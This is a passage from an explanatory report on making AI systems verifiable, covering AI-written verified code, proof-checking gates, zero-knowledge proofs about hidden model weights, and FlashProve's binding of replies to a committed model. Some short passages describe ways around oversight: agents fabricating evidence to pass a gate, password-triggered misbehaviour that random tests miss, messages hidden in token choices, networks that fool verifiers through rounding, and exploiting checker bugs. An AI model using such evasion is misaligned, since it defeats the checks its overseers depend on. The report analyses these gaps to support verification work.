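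For a harder test, the team had AI write solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, translated them into Lean, and generated statements about them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each. These proofs must handle details that mathematics can ignore. For example, a 32-bit number has a maximum value, so a proof may have to show that no addition in a loop exceeds it. The success rate was 84% for statements about unusual inputs but only 31% for explicit contracts, which state what a program requires and guarantees. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI agent wrote them.

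Larger programs are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the code for all parts of a project and prove that it met every specification. The best agent fully completed 27 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. Most failures involved properties that span several parts of a program, such as the consistency of a communication protocol. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of first proving general results that they could reuse.

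Sometimes an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification and was easier to verify. This is an advantage of writing the code and the proof together. But the simpler algorithm may lose useful properties of the original that the specification doesn't mention, such as its speed.

Proving short programs correct now depends mostly on computing time rather than expert labour. Writing the specification now causes more problems than the proof. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to check CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises with human-written specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of those specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. When the specification and the rest of the exercise were sound, the most successful agents produced a verified program in up to 96% of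 cases.

AI provers can also help find mistakes in specifications. In Vero, an agent may submit a formal proof that no program could satisfy a specification, and such proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Parties to an exchange could likewise run their own provers on a draft specification to catch contradictions.

### How much can become code

Vericoding has mostly been applied to software that people already know how to write. In November 2025, Tegmark said his group was verifying the messaging app Signal. Replacing a general AI system would also require code for skills that so far exist only in networks.

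Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted as code. He notes that cats cannot write any of their knowledge as code, while people can write a modest part of theirs, and he expects systems close to superintelligence to be very good at it. He gives the example of a scientist who works out an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. We would ask for the code and verify it, and would not need to put the scientist in the cockpit.

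The progress of AI provers gives this some indirect support. More capable models can write more complicated code and prove more about it, which they would need to do to turn their own knowledge into verified software. But the benchmarks start from a written specification and don't measure how much of a model's knowledge the code captures. The amount of knowledge that can be extracted could grow while its share of the model's total knowledge falls, if the rest grows faster.

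Human experience also gives reason for doubt. People recognise faces and understand speech easily, but the rules they wrote down for these skills never worked as well as the networks that later learned them from examples. Greater intelligence might overcome this, or the skills might depend on so many small, irregular details that no orderly program can reproduce them. MIPS had a milder version of this problem when its networks used continuous quantities instead of a few distinct states.

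The rocket example avoids the difficulty because flying a rocket has a well-understood physical model and a clear goal, while conversation has neither. A developer could keep a network for recognising pedestrians and use verified code to decide when a car brakes, but the proof would have to assume that the network recognises them correctly.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to be at least as capable as the artificial general intelligence they want to control before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code. Developers would then have to build and run the dangerous system before they could replace it with a safe one. Using a separate AI to study the network might avoid this, but only if interpretability methods advance enough to work on networks far larger than those in MIPS.

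### A proof for each action

Another approach keeps the network but requires a proof for each action it proposes. A separate program, the gate, checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. The proof concerns only the action and the rule.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes how this could work for AI agents that book flights, approve invoices or install software. A digital signature shows who requested an action, but not whether the action is allowed. Gabbay proposes attaching a certificate that shows the action obeys an agreed rule.

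The rule first has to become an equation that cryptographic proof systems can handle. Gabbay translates each logical statement into a polynomial expression that equals 0 if the statement is true and is positive if it is false:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of the expressions for P and Q, because two non-negative numbers add up to 0 only if both are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes their product, which is 0 if at least one of them is 0.

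Suppose that an agent may pay only the exact amount on an invoice, and only to supplier 17 or supplier 42. If p is the payment, v is the amount on the invoice and r is the supplier's number, the rule becomes:

(p − v)² + (r − 17)² · (r − 42)² = 0

A payment of 500 to supplier 42 for an invoice of 500 gives 0, so the gate allows it. A payment of 600 for the same invoice gives 10,000, so the gate rejects it.

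Checking this equation directly would be easy if everything in it were public. Cryptography becomes useful when some of the values are secret. In general, the certificate proves a statement of this form:

there is a w such that R(pub, w) = 0

Here R is the expression for the rule and the proposed action, pub is the public information, and w is the secret information, such as the contents of the invoice. The certificate also identifies the action, the version of the rule, and the approved settings of the proof system. The gate can then confirm that the payment follows the rule without access to the invoice.

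Because the rule requires only that "there is" a matching invoice, a dishonest agent could invent one for any amount it wanted to pay, and the equation would still hold. So the rule would also have to require something the agent cannot fake, such as the supplier's digital signature on the invoice.

Such a certificate could require much less computation than a proof of inference, because it covers only the rule, however large the network is, while a proof of inference has to cover the network's entire computation. But every new action needs a new proof, whereas one proof about a program covers all its future runs. Gabbay presents a design without measurements, and leaves to future work how much computation producing certificates takes and the testing of the translation software.

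### What this offers an exchange

Both approaches let a developer prove something useful without mentioning the network's weights. If the developer replaces the network with code, it can send the code and an ordinary proof, and the other side can check them as the kernel does in proof-carrying code. This is attractive when the code is not especially valuable, as with the controls of a power station.

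If each action comes with a proof, the developer never has to disclose the network or its skills. The developer can also retrain the network without preparing a new safety proof, because the rule and the gate stay the same. This is a big advantage for developers who update their models every few weeks.

The gate can only enforce what its rule covers. A rule that limits the size of each payment, for example, would allow a hundred permitted payments that together empty an account, unless it also limits the running total. For a chatbot, the action is the reply, so the rule would have to define dangerous text. The method therefore best suits systems that act through a few well-defined channels, such as a payment service or a DNA synthesiser.

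Certificates are also more useful to a party that can block actions without them. A bank can refuse every payment request that lacks a valid certificate, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. A rival government that wants to know what an AI does inside another country's laboratories can't block uncertified actions there. The laboratory could send it certificates for a thousand harmless actions and carry out others without any.

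The two approaches can work together. A gate is ordinary software, and a simple one could be small enough for current AI provers to verify. It contains none of the network's skills, so its owner can disclose both the code and the proof without revealing much of value. The other side would then know exactly which actions the gate allows, but would still need evidence that the AI cannot bypass it.

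## Proving a property while keeping the weights secret

A developer can disclose a gate and its proof because neither contains the network's weights. A proof about the network itself that keeps the weights secret needs the zero-knowledge layer described at the start. Written out, the statement to prove is:

there are W, r and p such that Commit(W; r) = c and Check(W, p) = accept

The weights W, a random number r and the formal proof or certificate p stay secret. The commitment c and the checker, with the specification built into it, are public. If c were computed without r, someone with a suspected copy of the weights could recompute c and confirm that the copy is genuine.

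After the developer publishes c, both sides agree on the specification, the checker and any facts about the network that the checker needs, such as its number of layers. The developer then runs the zero-knowledge proof, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. In an interactive version, the verifier sends random challenges during the proof. In a non-interactive version, the developer produces a single file that anyone can check later.

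*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that such a proof system needs. One is completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true claim always convinces the verifier.

Knowledge soundness means that a prover who convinces the verifier must have values of W, r and p that fit the statement, except with negligible probability. Proving only that such values exist would show very little. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights share the same commitment, and some of them probably satisfy the specification even if the developer's model does not. Cryptographers therefore require an extractor, a procedure that could recover the secret values from any successful prover by rerunning it with different challenges. Since nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights with the same commitment,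 the recovered weights must be the committed ones.

Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have produced the whole conversation alone. In the example of the two coloured balls, the verifier knows each time whether he swapped them, so he could write down a list of correct answers without the prover. That list would look exactly like the record of a real session, so the record can't contain anything new about the balls. A real session convinces him only because the prover answered without seeing his hands. Some protocols guarantee this secrecy only if the verifier follows the rules. Rivals would need one that also protects the prover from a verifier who cheats.

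### The two-neuron network with hidden weights

The small network verified earlier has two ReLU neurons, and its output never exceeds 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If its owner hides the weights, the other side sees only the network's shape:

h₁ = ReLU(a·x₁ + b·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(c₁·x₁ + c₂·x₂)

y = e·h₁ + f·h₂

The secret values are a = 1, b = −1, c₁ = −1, c₂ = 1, e = 1 and f = 1. The earlier proof needed only two cases because the two sums always have opposite signs. A verifier who can't see the weights doesn't know that, so the simplest checker goes through all four combinations of positive and negative sums.

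When only the first neuron is active, the network reduces to three equations:

h₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂

h₂ = 0

y = e·h₁ + f·h₂

The certificate multiplies them by e, f and 1, which were 1, 1 and 1 in the earlier certificate. Adding the results gives y = u·x₁ + v·x₂, with u = e·a and v = e·b. For inputs between 0 and 1, this is at most max(u, 0) + max(v, 0). Here u is 1 and v is −1, so y is at most 1. The limit is also 1 when only the second neuron is active, and 0 in the other two cases.

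To hide the weights, the prover has to express these checks as equations that a zero-knowledge proof system can handle. The equation u = e·a is already in the right form. For the maximum, the prover supplies a secret number U and shows that:

U · (U − u) = 0, with U ≥ 0 and U − u ≥ 0

The equation forces U to be either 0 or u, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) compute maximums this way in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. They prove that a number is not negative by showing that it appears in a public table of the whole numbers from 0 up to some limit. Fractions have to become whole numbers first, so if V is the corresponding maximum for v, the condition U + V ≤ 1.5 becomes 2U + 2V ≤ 3.

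The prover then shows in zero knowledge that it knows weights and multipliers that satisfy all these equations, and that the weights match the commitment. The verifier learns that y never exceeds 1.5, but not that the true maximum is 1 or that the two neurons mirror each other.

### Checking a secret formal proof

Researchers have built this kind of protocol for several general forms of proof. The best documented is ZKUNSAT, which Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues describe in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022). Verification tools often translate the question of whether a program can go wrong into a formula of true-or-false variables that has a solution only if it can. A proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning it has no solution, therefore proves that the program is safe.

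Such a proof can consist of resolution steps. Each step takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and joins what remains of them. For example, suppose a formula contains these clauses:

- overflow
- not overflow, or carry
- not carry

The first two clauses give "carry". Combining this with the third leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction, so the three clauses can't all be true.

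ZKUNSAT checks such steps in secret by turning each clause into a polynomial. If "carry" has the number 5 and "not overflow" has the number 8, the clause "carry" becomes X − 5, and the clause "carry or not overflow" becomes (X − 5)(X − 8). One clause implies another if its polynomial divides the other's, so the prover supplies the missing factor, here X − 8, and shows that the product is right. Comparing both sides at a random value of X is enough, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. A cryptographic memory lets the prover fetch earlier clauses without revealing which ones it uses.

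Luo and colleagues tested ZKUNSAT on four Linux and Windows device drivers, and each safety proof took less than five minutes to verify. They also tried larger proofs about programs that calculate with decimal numbers. Seven of these, with 35,000 to 481,000 steps, took between three minutes and about three hours. ZKUNSAT ran out of memory on an eighth, which had 600,000 steps.

Memory is still the main limit. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs for problems from a 2002 solver competition. With 32 GB of memory, it could certify only 220 of them. Modern solvers save space by combining many resolution steps into one line, but ZKUNSAT has to unfold every line and commit to each intermediate clause. Checking the combined lines directly raised the number to 281, but it revealed how many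 steps each line contained. The researchers hid this by padding short lines and splitting long ones until each had exactly 16 steps. This version certified about 62% more proofs than the original ZKUNSAT. A competing system, ZK-ProVer, produces non-interactive proofs that are faster to check, but in some tests it needed ten times as much memory as ZKUNSAT.

ZKUNSAT hides the proof, but in these tests the formula and the program were public. It can also work with a secret formula, but Luo and colleagues leave open how to show that a secret formula correctly describes a secret program. An exchange of safety proofs needs that step, because otherwise a developer could prove that some harmless formula has no solution and claim that the formula describes the model. In the example with two neurons, the checker avoids this problem by building its equations directly from the committed weights.

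Other systems accept richer kinds of proof:

- *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends ZKUNSAT's technique to formulas with "for all" and "there is".
- Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, in *ZKSMT*, present a virtual machine that checks proofs in satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines true-or-false logic with theories such as arithmetic. This suits neural networks better, because their equations don't have to be broken down into individual bits.
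- zkPi, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, does the same for theorems in Lean. SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner* reports that the US National Security Agency gave it an award.

zkPi would suit a developer who has replaced a network with verified code but considers the code too valuable to hand over. The developer would still have to show that the code in the theorem is the code it committed to. zkPi also covers only part of Lean. *microlean macrolean*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that it omits quotient types, which let a proof treat different objects as equal, and that its designers built the checker's equations by hand. The students wrote their own checker in Lurk, a programming language for zero-knowledge proofs. Until such checkers cover all of Lean, some proofs would have to be rewritten before anyone could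 exchange them in secret.

### What this would cost for a neural network

The closest existing systems for networks certify fairness. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine systems that certify properties of secret models. Two of them, by Yadav and colleagues and by Franzese and colleagues, keep checking the model while it is in use. Yadav and colleagues' system certifies individual fairness, which roughly means that a model treats similar people alike. This resembles the stability condition for images, but the guarantee covers only the queries customers have submitted, whereas a safety specification would usually have to cover all inputs.

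By a rough calculation, checking one of Marabou's certificates in zero knowledge would take about five hours. Checking one leaf takes about one multiplication per weight, so an average certificate, with 13,000 leaves for 13,000 weights, takes about 170 million multiplications and a similar number of additions. The estimate assumes the same rate as in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), where proving a computation with 51 million operations took 46 minutes.

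A zero-knowledge proof would be practical for an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Newer proof systems such as FlashProve are much faster, so the cryptography is unlikely to be the main obstacle for large models. But the prover first needs a certificate for the zero-knowledge proof to hide, and no current tool can produce one for a safety property of a large language model.

### Proving a test score

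A developer without a certificate can prove something weaker, that the committed model achieved a certain score on a test:

there are W and r such that Commit(W; r) = c and f_W answers a share s of the test questions correctly

The prover runs the model on each question, proves that the committed weights produced each answer, and counts the correct answers. This doesn't require a formal proof about how the network behaves on other inputs.

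South and colleagues built a general tool for this. It translates a model into equations and produces two files, a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The cost depends mainly on how many operations the model performs, so a model with fewer weights can take longer to prove:

| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3 seconds | 390 MB |
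| Small text model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.1 million | 2.4 minutes | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 GB |

A language model needs one proof for each token it generates. Proving nanoGPT's answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions, at one token per answer, would have taken 32 days of computing, although the developer could run the proofs in parallel. Checking each proof took only 2.7 seconds. South and colleagues concluded that their system was not yet suitable for the largest models.

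ZKAUDIT, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. The developer commits to a training dataset, then proves each training step in zero knowledge and commits to the final weights. An auditor can then choose a function of the data and the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough for a phone, proving the training step for one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

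The cost of an audit depended on the question:

- Estimating how a film recommender ranked a particular film, to see whether the provider was suppressing it, cost $0.42 for an accuracy of 5 percentage points and $10.59 for 1 point.
- Checking about 1,000 training images for copyrighted pictures cost $108.
- Finding out how the recommender would have behaved under different training conditions cost $8,456, mainly because the developer had to train it twice.

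By 2026, model size had become much less of a barrier, because FlashProve's proofs can cover the individual answers of a large language model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks that researchers have worked on: proving that a developer trained a model as declared, that the model achieved a reported score, and that it produced a given answer. All three concern whether someone carried out a particular computation correctly, and none involves a claim about every input.

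### Making a test score mean something

An accurate certified score can still mislead. Luck and colleagues found that a model certified at over 99% accuracy could score under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked, but the proof covered only the test questions. Six of the nine systems they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this problem.

Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. The order of the steps achieves this:

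1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws n new test cases at random from an agreed distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on these cases.

The developer can't adapt the model to the test, because the commitment already fixes the weights when the auditor draws the cases. The sample therefore supports a conclusion about the whole distribution. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a margin. The model passes if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. Luck and colleagues prove two guarantees:

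- A model with a true error rate of at most t passes, except with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²).
- A model with a true error rate above t + 2δ fails, except with about the same probability.

The second guarantee holds even if the developer is dishonest. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.02, both probabilities are below one in a thousand. If the parties set t at 5%, a model passes if it errs on at most 7% of the sample, and the auditor can be confident that its true error rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

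The proof takes more computation and storage as the number of cases grows. At FlashProve's reported rates, 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would produce about 190 GB of proofs, which would take two days to check on one machine. That is feasible for a government that wants to know how often a model gives wrong medical advice.

Rare disasters require far larger tests. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same 99.9% confidence, the parties would need about 6.9 million test cases even if the model failed none of them, because (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ falls to one in a thousand only when n is that large. The guarantee would also apply only to the agreed distribution. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password would almost certainly pass, because a random sample would practically never include the password, whereas a proof for every input would cover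 that prompt too.

Every test also needs new questions, because the developer has to see them to compute the answers. Luck and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't safely rely on public test sets or reuse a set that the developer has largely seen. This is a problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a government checking whether a rival's model can help with biological weapons would have to give the rival thousands of expert questions, and new ones for every version of the model. A secure enclave like the one in the OpenMined trial could hide the questions as well as the weights, but the parties would then have to trust the hardware.

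The remedy works for accuracy and some kinds of fairness, but it is hard to apply to claims about training, because the developer chooses the training data and the auditor can't replace it with a random sample. ZKAUDIT, for example, proves that a developer trained a model on the committed data but doesn't protect against manipulated data. Luck and colleagues suggest that the people who supply the records could sign them, but they leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would be secure. Signatures also don't show what the permitted records contain, which would be a problem for a developer who wants to prove that a model wasn't trained on certain weapons research.

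### What the verifier still learns

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the statement being proved or the public information, so the parties have to decide how much they can safely make public.

The network's architecture is usually public, because the equations to prove depend on it. ZKAUDIT reveals the full architecture. South and colleagues say that their system reveals the general type, such as whether a model is a transformer, and that future versions could hide details like the number of layers by making the proofs larger. For example, a developer could add dummy layers and prove the statement for the larger network. For a company whose advantage is an unusual design, revealing that design may be nearly as damaging as revealing some of the weights.

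The size of a secret proof also reveals something about the model. ZKUNSAT reveals the number of steps and the length of the longest clause, and the version by Karthikeyan and colleagues still reveals the number of lines. If a developer proves the same specification for two versions of a model, and the second proof is ten times as long, the other side can guess that the new version is more complicated or harder to verify. Padding every proof to an agreed size would hide this, but then even the smallest proof would take as much computation as the largest.

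The property being proved can itself reveal sensitive information. A proof that a model never outputs designs for a particular type of missile guidance system may suggest that its developer had reason to worry about them. An extreme case is possible in ZKAUDIT, where an auditor may ask for any function of the training data and weights, including one that returns the data. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the result was correct, but the result itself would disclose the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the developer may refuse such a request.

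Repeated answers are the hardest leak to control. In the example with two neurons, the verifier could ask for proofs that y never exceeds 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and so on. If the developer supplies every proof it can, each answer, even a refusal, halves the range in which the true maximum may lie, and 20 answers narrow it to about a millionth of the original range. Yes-or-no answers can't reveal all of a large model, because each carries at most one bit and the weights contain billions, but they can reveal a particular fact the developer wanted to keep secret.

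Test answers reveal much more information. South and colleagues warn that if a developer publishes the proof for each answer, others can use the answers to train a copy of the model, and could also analyse them for properties the developer never agreed to disclose, such as whether a face-recognition system works worse for some groups of people. An additional zero-knowledge proof can hide the individual answers and reveal only the total score. The parties can limit the leak further by agreeing in advance on a fixed list of statements to prove, and by proving only that a score is above a threshold.

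## Checking the proof and tying it to the model in use

The verifier runs a checker that accepts or rejects the proof, whether or not the proof has a zero-knowledge layer. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for acceptance to mean what the parties agreed. For a formal proof in Lean, it consists of the checker's core (the kernel), the axioms, the translation of the specification into Lean, the compiler used to build the kernel, and the hardware. Even if all of these are correct, the verifier learns only that the proof is valid and still needs evidence that the model in use is the one the proof covers.

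### What the verifier has to trust

People and AI agents can search for a Lean proof any way they like, because its acceptance depends only on the kernel's check. The kernel's designers keep it small so that people can inspect it.

Small kernels still have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that the developers of the proof assistant Coq had found about one critical bug a year on average. Such a bug can let someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including "this model is safe". Mathematicians rarely run into these bugs, but a dishonest AI developer would search for them.

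Independent checkers make such a search harder. Lean's reference kernel is a C++ program. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several other kernels, including two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and a public site where anyone can submit a kernel of their own. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug. In an exchange, each side could write its own kernel, keep the code secret, and accept a proof only if both that kernel and the reference kernel accept it. The prover would then have to find a flaw in a program it has never seen. This doesn't help if both kernels contain the same mistake, copied from a description of the logic.

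The verifier also has to check which axioms the proof uses. A developer could add an axiom that the model is safe and derive the specification from it in one line. Lean also accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Both are easy to catch, because Lean can list the axioms and placeholders a theorem depends on, and the list stays short even for enormous proofs. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the AI model Claude proved the theorem in about eleven days using only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholders.

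Proofs about neural networks contain long calculations, which a kernel performs slowly. Lean offers a shortcut called `native_decide`, which runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result. The verifier must then also trust Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. The parties should therefore agree beforehand whether to allow the shortcut.

Errors in the translation of the specification are harder to catch, because the kernel has only the Lean version and can't compare it with what the parties meant. A related problem arose with SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced a project to verify all of the system's core components in Lean. Gunton later reported on an Ethereum Foundation site that the project had established strong security properties for certain parts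 of the system, but that it had known limitations and reviewers had since discovered further gaps.

Zero-knowledge proofs require the verifier to trust the mathematics of the protocol, which is often new. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that the security of the company's VEIL protocol depended on about 30 pages of delicate arguments that had not been peer reviewed, so the company decided to check them formally.

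A protocol can also fail because of how it represents numbers. Many proof systems calculate only with remainders after division by a prime p. With p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so a checker without safeguards would accept the claim that 5 + 4 = 2. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and has to show that no value in the model's computation gets large enough to cause this error. Its test suite includes forged proofs designed to exploit the problem, including one that changes every token a small test model generates. The checker rejects this forgery, but would have accepted it if one numerical condition in the protocol had been looser.

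The verifier can run the checker on a computer it bought itself and repeat the check on a different machine to rule out a hardware fault. This is an advantage over a secure enclave, where the verifier has to trust the manufacturer of a chip in the other side's building.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verification tools treat a network as if it computed with exact numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

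Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a neuron has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact sum is 0.8. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, so the final sum is 1.

Let s be this sum, and let the next neuron compute ReLU(s − 0.9). A positive output triggers some forbidden behaviour. In exact arithmetic, s is 0.8, so we can prove that the neuron stays off. On a computer that adds the small numbers first, s is 1 and the neuron switches on.

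Jia and Rinard demonstrated failures of this kind in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They found inputs on which a trained network broke a stability property that a verification tool had supposedly proved. They also built networks that led another tool to wrong conclusions. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verification tool they tested was vulnerable.

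Certificates with exact fractions don't solve this problem, because they remove rounding errors only from the checker's arithmetic, and the network in use still rounds. Its results can even vary from one run to the next. *Sable* notes that they depend on the software, how many requests the server handles together, and the order of additions.

One remedy is to leave a margin. If rounding can change the output by at most r, a proof in exact arithmetic that y ≤ 1.5 − r guarantees y ≤ 1.5 on the real computer. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, y never exceeds 1, so the specification would tolerate rounding errors of up to 0.5. In a deep network, however, the worst-case rounding error can grow with every layer until no useful margin is left.

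The other remedy is to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. The order of additions then makes no difference, as long as no sum gets too large for the computer to store. The safety proof and the proof of inference can therefore both refer to exactly the function that the server computes.

The integer model may be less accurate than the original. *Sable* compares an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, with the usual 16-bit version. Both versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit version. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 88.0% compared with 88.6%. When handling 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. Many services could accept these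 losses. But the integer version is a different model, so earlier safety tests of the original don't automatically apply to it.

### How FlashProve ties a reply to a model

FlashProve is the most detailed evidence so far that a very large model's replies can be tied to a commitment without revealing the weights. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and published the code.

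The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download from Meta. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights to process each token. The team started from a compressed version with 4 bits per weight and replaced the remaining calculations with integer arithmetic and lookup tables.

To commit to the weights, the provider encodes them with a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy so that changing even one weight changes much of the encoded data. It then hashes each piece of this data into a short fingerprint and repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the provider later reveal a single piece and show that it belongs to the commitment. For each reply, the provider writes the model's computation as equations and proves in zero knowledge that the committed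 weights satisfy them. The client can check this proof without a graphics processor.

Checking is much cheaper than repeating the computation because a few random tests can replace a huge number of multiplications. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses such a test in a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Take this small product:

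X = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = XW = [19 22; 43 50]

A semicolon starts a new row. To test whether Y is correct, choose a random number z and compare two sums. For z = 10, the first uses only Y:

19 + 22·10 + 43·100 + 50·1,000 = 54,539

The second combines each column of X with the matching row of W:

(1 + 3·100)(5 + 6·10) + (2 + 4·100)(7 + 8·10) = 54,539

If someone changes the 50 in Y to 51, the first sum becomes 55,539 and the test fails. The two sums are polynomials in z, so, as in ZKUNSAT, a false claim passes for only a few values of z, here at most three. For a 1,024 × 5,000 matrix multiplied by a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, the test reduces the number of equations to prove from about 26 billion to about 30 million.

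Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. Checking takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and only 21 seconds on a single thread. The overhead is 72 times relative to vLLM, a common serving program, and rose to 94 times at the heaviest load. *Sable* and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cite almost the same figures, with 111 tokens per second and an overhead of 71 to 93 times. All these figures come from Anthropic's own measurements.

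This overhead is relative to reading a prompt, which a model can do for many tokens at once. Generating a reply one token at a time takes more computing per token, so the overhead would be proportionally smaller for long replies.

By comparison, Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, making it more than 5,000 times slower. It also notes that the company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results.

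### What a FlashProve proof covers

According to *Sable*, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one the model rates most likely after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's main benchmark used this setting. The provider can instead have FlashProve check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring the top-rated token each time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this option made no measurable difference to speed.

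The looser standard is necessary for replies from an ordinary server. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated with conventional rounded arithmetic matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is expected, because the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If such differences were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply would match completely with a probability of 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

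With a looser standard, a dishonest provider can hide a message in its choice among acceptable tokens, just as an AI could in its choice among acceptable designs. The strict standard rules this out but requires the provider to serve the integer model.

FlashProve also doesn't cover random sampling, although most chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Sable* shows how a proof can include it. The client contributes to a random seed, so the provider can't choose the seed alone. The seed determines a number between 0 and 1 for each token. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the number is 0.6, the model must output the second token, which covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8. The prompt, the weights and the seed then determine the whole reply.

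*Sable* also proves that the reply ends where it should, whereas FlashProve accepts a shortened reply as complete. For Qwen2.5-32B, *Sable* needs 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents of computing to prove a 4,096-token sequence. But its proof is 141 MB and doesn't hide the weights.

FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and its limit of 1,024 tokens is far shorter than many real conversations. Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. A provider could delay every proof until a fixed time, but this would work only if the slowest proof were always ready by then. To keep the weights hidden, the provider also has to make a new commitment after every 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests.

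The strongest assurance applies to the slow Lean verifier. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret, and that this verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all agree. Someone has to compare them by hand. A cautious rival could use the fast C++ verifier every day, then use the Lean verifier to recheck every disputed proof and a random sample of the rest.

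None of the prover has been formally verified. If the verifier is sound, a bug in the prover can't make a false statement pass, but it could leak the weights through an otherwise valid proof. The developer therefore has more reason than its rival to inspect the prover. Ticong adds that Anthropic describes the published code as an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

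### What a thousand replies would cost

Suppose a regulator wants proofs for 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to produce them. Processing the same text without proofs would take about two minutes of GPU time.

At about 19 MB each, the proofs would occupy 19 GB. Checking them one after another at 17 seconds each would take 4.7 hours. Using 24 threads for one proof saves only four seconds compared with using one, so it would be faster to check 24 proofs at once, each on its own thread. If the computer has enough memory for that, the whole job would take about 15 minutes.

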